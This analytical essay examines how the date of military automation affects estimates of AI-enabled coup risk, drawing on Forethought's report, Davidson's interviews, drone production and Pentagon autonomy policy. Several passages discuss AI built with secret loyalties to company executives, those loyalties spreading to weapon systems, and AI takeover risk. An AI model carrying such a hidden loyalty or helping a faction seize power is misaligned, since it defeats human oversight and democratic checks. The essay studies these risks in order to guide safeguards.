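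If Brooks is right about robot prices but wrong about robot hands, a rich country could still build a robot army. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), argues that machines that lift real loads can't shrink the way computer chips did, and that prices might eventually fall by a factor of four. Todd's estimates imply a fall by a factor of ten to fifty. But the United States could afford a million robots even at a quarter of Todd's starting price of $100,000, which would cost $25 billion. At the full starting price they would cost $100 billion, which it could spread over several years.

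### Whether mass-produced drones could replace soldiers

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects militaries to automate whether or not AGI arrives. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early battles. He thinks any country will lose if it keeps people "in the loop" (approving each action) or even "on the loop" (watching and able to step in).

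Lacey's best evidence is Ukraine's drone production. Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy he puts at 1/125 the size of America's, and it aims to double that output within a year. He concludes that American industry could make hundreds of millions without AGI. Scaling Ukraine's current output to the size of the American economy would give a billion, so his figure is modest, provided the factories could get the parts.

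He is probably right that huge numbers of armed machines could be built before AI transforms industry. But annual drone output is a poor guide to how many soldiers the drones could replace. Eight million a year is about 22,000 a day. Many of these drones explode on their first flight, which makes them more like artillery shells than infantrymen, who can fight day after day.

Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), which notes that they let people carry out strikes remotely. Soldiers still operate the drones, though from further away, and other people have to arm and launch them. Drones have taken over some of the work of artillery and aircraft in Ukraine, but they have mostly assisted soldiers, and Ukraine still needs infantry to hold its trenches.

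Lacey accepts this, and the army in his forecast, one of the boldest of 2026, is only partly automated. His AI-controlled battle is essentially a campaign of strikes. He expects that the losing side may refuse to give up, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles first, and the fighting would then return to the ground. He quotes the historian T. R. Fehrenbach, who wrote that a country can bomb land forever but can only hold it by putting young men "into the mud". Lacey also wants to keep a professional force because he warns that AI may collapse when it meets something outside its training data.

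Garrison and police work would be harder still for drones, and a ruler needs a great deal of it to stay in power. Cameras and drones can watch a gate, but searching a truck requires hands. A drone can follow a suspect across a city, but someone else has to arrest him, search his flat and guard him afterwards.

Violence takes much less dexterity than an arrest. When Romania's army stopped using force against protesters in 1989, it withheld something that armed drones can already supply. Drone production therefore matters to whether soldiers can still check a coup by refusing orders, since a force that can't run a garrison can still be very dangerous to a crowd. The remaining check is that the drones' crews could refuse to operate them.

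Fewer people are needed to operate military drones. Lacey reports that in a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time, and that China soon claimed one soldier could control 200. At the American ratio, a leader would need the consent of only ten people to use a thousand drones.

### How far the American military had gone

The American system with the clearest results is Smart Maven, which combines hundreds of sources of data to find targets. Lacey says it made targeting five times as fast, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude made it ten times faster again. He credits it with enabling over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, about 340 a day. Officially, these systems assist soldiers. The Pentagon told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that its AI does not "autonomously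 select or strike targets".

But assistance can leave a person with very little to do. Lacey cites reports that early in the war in Gaza, an Israeli system called Lavender produced targets so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each. An officer can still reject a target in that time, but he has little chance to find a reason to.

The same Bloomberg report describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine contrasts current practice, in which people initiate actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, but it also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

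On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them to all the armed services. New commands are rare, and the last was Space Command in 2019. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Two months after the announcement, the team in charge was still setting deadlines to firm up the plan, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

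The Pentagon's autonomous weapons command should be fully working in October 2027, according to Kommersant's *Хегсет объявил о создании командования по развитию автономного оружия*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It has replaced no soldiers so far. The plan shows that the political will exists, and that a motivated Pentagon expects to need a year just to set up the headquarters.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

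The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them under realistic conditions. Senior officials must normally approve a new system before formal development begins and again before it enters service.

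The directive would permit a fully autonomous weapon that passed its senior reviews, and it doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though people often take it for a ban or for such a rule. It doesn't specify how much judgment is "appropriate". Some kinds of system are exempt from the senior reviews, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for others in cases of urgent military need.

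The rule may also change soon. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. An update would first have to define its terms, and Tan (2026) argued in July that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

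Even if everyone followed it, the directive would do little to preserve soldiers as a check on coups, because it calls for human judgment over the use of force but doesn't require the consent of many people. One commander who gives an order to ten thousand machines is exercising that judgment. Forethought notes that today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, while its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. That design is sensible when there are thousands of operators, but if one person directed the whole force, it would in effect make the force loyal to that person alone.

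### How long procurement and testing take

Weapons also have to get through ordinary bureaucracy. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 lists approvals that had been slowing defences against drones, including permission to connect to military networks, access to radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo bars services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed. It also warns that buying a system doesn't count as a success until operators have the training and permission to use it.

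If fielding a device that stops drones takes this much paperwork, fielding a robot that could kill people without an operator should take longer. However, the memo is meant to cut approval times for tested systems "from months to days or weeks", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take ten days, and officials can give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. It is too early to know whether this will work, but the delays were months long, and it would take a great many of them to delay an automated army by decades.

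Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety- or security-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If AI came to write weapons software a thousand times as fast as people do, most of it would have to wait for human reviewers, just as human review of Claude's code became the limiting factor at Anthropic. The reviewers would also be among the few people able to notice a secret loyalty. A government in a hurry would have a strong reason to drop the approval rule, which would also remove that safeguard.

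Officers also have careers to protect. A general gains from drones that make his brigade more effective but may lose from software that makes brigade staffs unnecessary, so officers would probably resist the automation of command most. They would keep a role in the battle that Lacey's essay describes. Machines run the battle, but staff officers write the "commander's intent", a plan that Lacey thinks would run to tens of thousands of pages and guide every decision the AI makes. A leader would still need these officers, but there would probably be far fewer of them than the officers who now pass on orders, and they would finish their work before the fighting started.

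### Whether rivalry would overcome caution

Forethought expects competition between states to outweigh caution, especially in a crisis. In a war, or under the threat of one, leaders might decide that poorly tested machines were the lesser evil. They could easily dismiss as speculative any warning that haste makes a coup more likely to succeed. Forethought also points to the security dilemma between the United States and China, in which each country arms for its own safety and so makes the other feel less safe.

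The US military was already under pressure to adopt AI quickly in 2026. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump had ordered the military and the security agencies to adopt AI faster. The new targeting doctrine justifies full autonomy partly by pointing to adversaries' progress, and Hegseth wants commanders to count delay as a risk. AI had not yet automated AI research, so the pressure could become much stronger.

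Ukraine is a harder test of whether rivalry and crisis are enough to automate an army. It has been fighting for its survival since 2022, has strong reasons to spare its soldiers, and, according to Lacey, is pushing to hand as much of the war as possible to AI tools. Yet even with millions of drones, it still can't do without infantry. This suggests that the main obstacle in 2026 was the machines' limited abilities, and that removing caution would not by itself bring the automated military much nearer. Once capable robots exist, though, a country in Ukraine's position would probably deploy them as fast as it could build them.

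International law is unlikely to add much delay. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare military AI with nuclear weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A drone that needs a pilot and one that doesn't might differ only in their software, which a government can change after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that negotiations are slow and AI changes quickly, so a treaty may be outdated before it is ready.

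Domestic checks may not be much stronger. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes existing checks on governments' military and police powers as weak. Legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee how governments use AI, and companies often can't see what their government customers do with it. The paper also warns that AI will replace officials who might have carried out unlawful orders slowly, so automation could itself remove some of the institutional delay.

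Some participants in online discussions of the Forethought report worried that leaders who believed in the danger of coups might respond by speeding up the race with China. Participants also debated whether a coup would end that race. One argued that AI would have to be very capable before it could make a coup possible, so a country with a large lead could soon end the international race too. The same participant conceded that this argument fails if the race is close. In a close race, a new ruler would face the same pressure to automate the army as the previous one, and fewer people would be in a position to object.

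A LessWrong post, *the coup that arrived early*, objects instead that events have moved faster than the timeline implicit in the Forethought report. Its main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model, which it presents as a case of exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. This is a fair criticism of anyone who waits for robot soldiers before worrying about coups, but it doesn't show that robot soldiers will come sooner.

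### What would count as evidence

Both sides expect the output of drones and humanoid robots to rise quickly and each operator to control more machines. Increases in these numbers attract attention, but they are little evidence for either side.

Better tests would look at manual dexterity and maintenance. Holson has proposed fifteen tasks for humanoid robots that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and wiping peanut butter off a hand. If ordinary commercial robots could soon do all fifteen, along with similar tasks they had not practised, Brooks's argument would be much weaker. If factory use is still at the proof-of-concept stage at the end of 2027, even after the growth that Counterpoint expects, his forecast of "decades" will look more reasonable.

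An army's progress toward full automation is better measured by the number of jobs robots have taken over than by the number of robots it owns. A military that bought 100,000 robots but kept the same number of infantry, mechanics and guards would not have replaced anyone. Much stronger evidence of a short delay would be an army closing an infantry battalion because robots had taken over its work, including the repairs, and those robots then operating through a winter without human crews.

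Institutional caution is easier to check because some of the relevant dates are near. If the new American command is late, or approvals still take months in 2027, bureaucracy is slower than Hegseth hopes. If the Pentagon drops the senior reviews from Directive 3000.09, or routinely waives them, it is becoming less cautious before the robots are ready, and armies may adopt them very soon after they work.

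## How the date enters estimates of coup risk

In 2025 Davidson twice put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, both times without giving a date for an automated military. His estimate must depend on some view of the date, because anyone who thought machines would never replace soldiers would have fewer kinds of coup to worry about. But someone could arrive at 10 percent whether they expected an automated military in 2035 or 2055.

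### Where the 10 percent comes from

In Forethought's report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk of extreme harm from AI-enabled coups "significant" if nobody intervenes. They believe countermeasures could reduce it to "very low levels" if work on them begins at once. They don't give a number for either level of risk.

In July 2025 Gus Docker, host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, asked Davidson about the risk of a coup over the next 30 years. Davidson said it was high and guessed "10% or something", with the United States in mind. He said his estimate would be around 2 percent if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends, according to the transcript from The Cognitive Revolution.

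Docker had asked about AI-enabled coups, so the 10 percent may not cover coups of every kind. If it doesn't, the difference of eight percentage points between the two estimates is not the risk that AI adds. Still, Davidson clearly thinks AI makes a coup several times more likely than politics alone would.

Davidson's 10 percent estimate also depends on politics. He based it partly on his expectation that AI progress will keep accelerating, but he also cited the lack of interest in regulating American AI companies and the president's success in expanding his own powers. If Congress regulated the companies and restrained the president, Davidson could lower his estimate without changing what he expects of robots.

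On AXRP he said 10 percent again, this time with no time limit, and added that the number was "very made up". (He gives roughly the same probability to AI systems taking over on their own account.) He then sketched how he might get there. He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that their chief executives will face few effective checks unless the government steps in, and that those executives will want somewhat more influence than they have. He is less sure about two further steps. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as building in a secret loyalty, before anyone had put controls in place to stop it. The plan would then have to work. Davidson gave each of these about 40 percent:

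0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

To get from 16 percent to 10, the fairly likely steps would need a combined chance of about 62 percent, which seems reasonable for several steps that are each likely but not certain. As he talked, Davidson wondered whether his answer should be higher, because a head of state could also attempt a coup and perhaps the two risks should be added. If each route had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 19 percent.

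This calculation contains no date, but the plan's chance of working depends on when armies use AI to control their weapons. One of Davidson's doubts about whether the plan would work is whether a company's secretly loyal AI could pass its loyalty on to the many different systems controlling an army's weapons, which is possible only if the army has such systems. Because the estimate has no time limit, he could assume that they will eventually exist without saying when.

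Davidson was more reluctant to give a number in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that any figure would be made up, and that he wouldn't be confident enough to put the chance of a coup below 1 percent. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, rated it "a fair bit higher" than that. Davidson also said a coup probably won't happen, mainly because power is widely distributed today and almost everyone has an interest in keeping it that way. These statements are consistent with his 10 percent estimate, but "10 percent" and "not confidently below 1 percent" are too rough to reflect a five-year change in the expected date of robot soldiers.

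### The next five years

Davidson gave no number for the next five years, although the Future of Life Institute's page for the July episode lists an estimate. When Docker asked for one, he said it was a tough question and that there was a risk. He would not think so, he said, if AI research could not set off an intelligence explosion, since AI is much better at coding and research than at controlling robots. He then described a sequence of events that he couldn't rule out. Counted from July 2025, it runs as follows:

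- By mid-2028, AI systems have taken over AI research.
- By mid-2029, a few people control superintelligent AI. It may be secretly loyal to them, or the government may be using AI that is openly loyal to the president.
- By mid-2030, the result is backsliding, political capture (a small group's control of political institutions) or robot soldiers.

This is the closest Davidson came to giving a date for robot soldiers, and it implies they could arrive only two years after AI research is automated. However, he was describing a possibility he could not rule out, which is much weaker than a forecast. Robot soldiers are also only one of the three endings. Someone who agrees with Brooks that capable robot hands are decades away could reject that ending and still accept the other two.

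The first date is close to March 2028, OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, though meeting that target would not mean full automation.

He saw no five-year risk without an intelligence explosion, which is a little odd because he said in the same interview that the AI of mid-2025 could already make backsliding worse. He may have meant that backsliding would be unlikely to end in a completed coup within five years. He told 80,000 Hours that Hugo Chávez and his movement took 10 to 20 years to remove almost all the checks on the Venezuelan government's power. At that pace, backsliding would raise a 30-year estimate but add very little to a five-year one.

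### The same total from different dates

A worked example shows how little the 10 percent reveals about the date. Only the 10 percent comes from Davidson. The other numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that

total risk = (chance of automated forces within 30 years × chance of a coup given them) + risk from other routes

"Automated forces" here means enough machines to make a coup possible without the soldiers' consent, which may be fewer than a fully automated military would have. The other routes are those that need no robot soldiers, and suppose they contribute 3 percentage points. The automated forces then have to account for the other 7. Several pairs of numbers would do that:

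| Chance that automated forces arrive within 30 years | Chance of a coup if they arrive | Contribution to the total | Total with other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| 35% | 20% | 7% | 10% |
| 14% | 50% | 7% | 10% |
| 7% | 100% | 7% | 10% |

A forecaster in the top row thinks that automated forces will probably exist by 2055 and that most countries in America's position would get through their arrival without a coup. A forecaster in the third row thinks they probably won't exist by then, but that a coup is as likely as not if they do. Both would answer "10 percent" to Docker's question. The total rules out only forecasts that put the chance of arrival below 7 percent, because the chance of a coup given arrival can't exceed 100 percent.

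Even that limit depends on the invented 3 percent. If other routes accounted for 8 of the 10 points, automated forces would need to contribute only 2, and a forecaster could reach the same total while giving them a 2 percent chance of arriving. Davidson did not say how he divides the 10 percent among routes. He told Docker that the ability to replace military personnel fully is the scariest capability and would ultimately drive "a lot of risk", so he probably attributes a good share of the 10 percent to automated forces.

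The forecasters' hidden assumptions would make them respond differently to news about robots. Suppose that everyone learned for certain that automated forces would arrive by 2035, and nothing else changed. The forecaster in the top row would raise the total from 10 to 13 percent, the one in the second row to 23 percent, and the one in the third row to 53 percent. They would then want very different amounts of effort spent on prevention, even though they had previously agreed on the total.

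The arrival date within the 30 years also matters. Docker's question covers the period up to July 2055, so the estimate includes 20 years of whatever danger follows if automated forces arrive in 2035, but only two if they arrive in 2053. Two people could both give these forces a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2055, and agree on how dangerous they are in the long run, but still give different 30-year estimates of coup risk because one expects them much later.

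### A danger that rises and then passes

The longer the danger lasts, the more of it those two years leave out. Docker asked whether the risk of AI-enabled coups would continue indefinitely or a country would pass through a period of higher risk and reach a stable state. Davidson replied, "I think we move through it."

The risk of a coup rises as machines replace soldiers and officials who could have refused to help. Davidson reasoned that AI systems will eventually do most of the work of the economy, the government and the army. If those systems uphold the checks on power, a would-be dictator will have nobody to recruit, which Davidson compared to living among people who would never help to undermine democracy. He concluded that a coup could then become impossible unless most people wanted one. He allowed for that exception because people should keep the ability to change how their AI behaves,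 so a majority could still vote to give up democracy.

The danger would also end if one person controlled the machines, because the coup would then have happened. "Passing through" the danger therefore does not necessarily mean that a coup has been avoided.

Davidson expects the risk to appear and then resolve, one way or the other, within about four years. He worries that this could all happen between two elections, before voters could respond. Politicians would still have some reason to behave, because they think ahead to future elections. A period of about four years can avoid a presidential election only if it is slightly shorter than four years and starts soon after one, and Americans also elect the House of Representatives every two years. Voters would therefore probably get some say, but perhaps only once, in electing a Congress that had already lost much of its influence.

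His comments to 80,000 Hours suggest that four years would be too short for backsliding alone. He struggled to see how an elected leader could quickly gain full control of the armed forces by legal means. Amending the Constitution takes supermajorities in Congress and among the states, and senators serve six-year terms. He mentioned two possible shortcuts. A president could set up a new legislature of doubtful legality and press the courts to accept it, as happened in Venezuela, or could push through careless automation of the military and then use the automated forces. The second shortcut again depends on when the military can be automated.

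If the danger begins when AI takes over AI research and ends only when law-abiding machines run the army, an estimate based on four years assumes that the entire delay fits within that period. It does in the five-year sequence, where robot soldiers may follow within two years. If the robots took 15 years, either the danger would last through several presidencies or the outcome would be settled long before the robots existed, perhaps because the AI that later designed them had already acquired its loyalties, good or bad.

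Many people would naturally think of coup risk as roughly constant from year to year, like the risk of an earthquake. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 10 percent risk comes to about 0.35 percent a year, 1.4 percent over a four-year presidential term and 1.7 percent over five years. If the whole 10 percent fell within a single four-year term, the risk would be about 2.6 percent a year during that term, more than seven times as high, and almost zero in the other 26 years.

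The difference matters for anyone who expects automation to come late. If the yearly risk is constant but starts ten years later than expected, there would be only 20 dangerous years before 2055, and the total risk would fall from 10 percent to about 6.8 percent. If the danger lasts four years whenever it comes, a ten-year delay would not change the total, provided that the four years still end before 2055.

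Wiblin objected to the idea that the danger passes. Because AI can be built to follow any instruction, he said, a safeguard that stops one group from seizing power might only leave the opportunity for another group later. Davidson replied that the early days of superhuman AI could go either way, but that a good outcome would then reinforce itself. Anyone who wanted to build an obedient AI for a coup would need help, and all the capable AI systems would refuse. He accepted that some people would still have AI that followed any instruction, but thought this tolerable as long as there were enough of them to keep one another in check and no single person had sole use of the most powerful systems, running on the most chips.

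The reply is reasonable, but it holds only if defenders keep their lead. As AI becomes more efficient, a system that once required a huge data centre will run on far fewer chips, and more people will be able to build one without help. The law-abiding systems would also be improving, and would probably have much more computing power. So the risk could fall a long way and stay low, but whether it approaches zero depends on how well people maintain the safeguards for decades afterwards.

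Countries would also face the danger at different times. Davidson described a scenario where the United States gets through safely, but China develops comparable AI a few years later and Xi Jinping uses it to make his control permanent. On AXRP he said that China and Russia were at very large risk of something like this "in the fullness of time", because their leaders have already taken at least half of the necessary steps. He gave no percentage for either country. His 10 percent estimate is for the United States and would be too low for the world.

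### When safeguards have to be ready

The Forethought report calls for safeguards to be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup. Because AI could assist in several ways, different safeguards are needed by different times.

Safeguards against secret loyalties have the earliest deadline. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there was no such risk yet because the systems of the time were not sophisticated enough to hide a loyalty well. But a loyalty could enter AI inside a company years before any army used the resulting systems, so raising the alarm only then might be too late. Wiblin suggested that a company in doubt could train a new system from scratch with everyone watching. Davidson agreed that this might work, but the company would have to do it without help from its best AI, which it could no longer trust, and while rivals kept advancing. Few companies would do this without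 clear evidence of a problem.

The deadline for audits for secret loyalties depends on when AI could take over AI research, not on when robots could replace soldiers. Someone who thinks robot infantry is 40 years away but AI could take over AI research in 2028 should want these audits before 2028.

Rules about access to AI have to be ready before one group's systems are far more capable than everyone else's. Davidson suggested, for example, giving the best AI for political strategy to 100 members of each party in Congress, along with people in the courts, the executive and the intelligence services. That would keep the balance between them without releasing the system publicly. Sharing the system would do little good if one faction had already been using it alone for a year.

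Some of the Forethought recommendations are specifically about armies: governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. These could wait until an army is about to deploy autonomous systems widely, so a forecast of military automation is most useful for them. But a government would be unwise to wait until the last moment, because a second supplier takes time to develop.

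There are political reasons to act before any of these deadlines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards while they don't know who would benefit from a coup. Once one president or executive is clearly ahead, that person has less reason to agree. Wiblin made a similar point about internal controls at companies, which seem normal when thousands of staff work under them and would be conspicuous to remove later. If a company first proposed them when five people directed all its AI, those five would have to agree to restrain themselves.

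Early safeguards might also stop anyone from planning a coup in the first place. Davidson doubts that many future coup leaders are plotting now. He thinks it more likely that someone with a lot of power will keep seeking a little more, and will consider a coup only after discovering that one would work.

According to the Forethought report, a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. But a president acting alone can't switch off limits that a company has built into the AI it supplies, and a company can't end government oversight on its own. These protections would fail if the president and the company worked together, which Wiblin and Davidson both regarded as especially dangerous.

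The time available also affects how good the safeguards can be. Davidson was optimistic that designers could make AI that most people could correct and no small group could use to seize power. When Wiblin suggested there might be only a couple of years to do this, Davidson agreed that the task became "tricky". Saying that AI shouldn't help with a coup is much easier than specifying which hacking tasks or kinds of political advice it should refuse, because companies and campaigns have legitimate uses for both.

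### Whether a later date lowers the risk

A later date would give people time to do this work. Legislators could decide whether military robots must put the law above the president, and researchers could improve their methods for finding hidden loyalties. More elections would take place before the danger arrived. A second company might also catch up with the leader. Davidson would particularly welcome that, because people could use one company's AI to audit the other's, and someone would be unlikely to have corrupted both.

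But a delay helps only if people use it, and institutions can weaken in the meantime. Davidson told Docker that several measures of American democracy, such as freedom of the press, had been declining. He expected many of the warning signs for an AI-enabled coup to worsen by default and none to improve. If he is right, a president who gets robots in 2045 might face weaker courts and a weaker Congress than one who gets them in 2035. On AXRP, he also doubted the value of refusing to sell advanced AI to autocracies. He worried that it would be "just a delaying tactic", since China would eventually develop its own and sell it to them.

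The effect of a delay also depends on which event is late. If the automation of AI research comes ten years later than expected, there are ten more years to prepare every safeguard. If only the robots are late, the deadline for dealing with secret loyalties does not change. Human soldiers would remain a check for longer, and auditors would have longer to find a hidden loyalty before it reached any weapons. But whoever had put it there would also have that time, and might have better AI than the auditors. The extra time would favour the auditors if they had access to AI as good as the company's, but probably not otherwise.

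A lower estimate of risk would not show whether anyone had used the time well. Take the first row of the earlier table, with a 70 percent chance that automated forces arrive within 30 years and a 10 percent chance of a coup if they do. Suppose that robotics disappoints and the chance of arrival falls to 35 percent, while governments do nothing:

0.35 × 10% + 3% = 6.5%

Now suppose that robotics stays on schedule and good laws halve the chance of a coup given automated forces:

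0.70 × 5% + 3% = 6.5%

The 30-year estimate can fall by the same amount because a robot army is expected later or because the country has become safer. In the first case, the army would be as dangerous as before whenever it arrived, and much of the risk may only have moved past 2055, outside the period the estimate covers.
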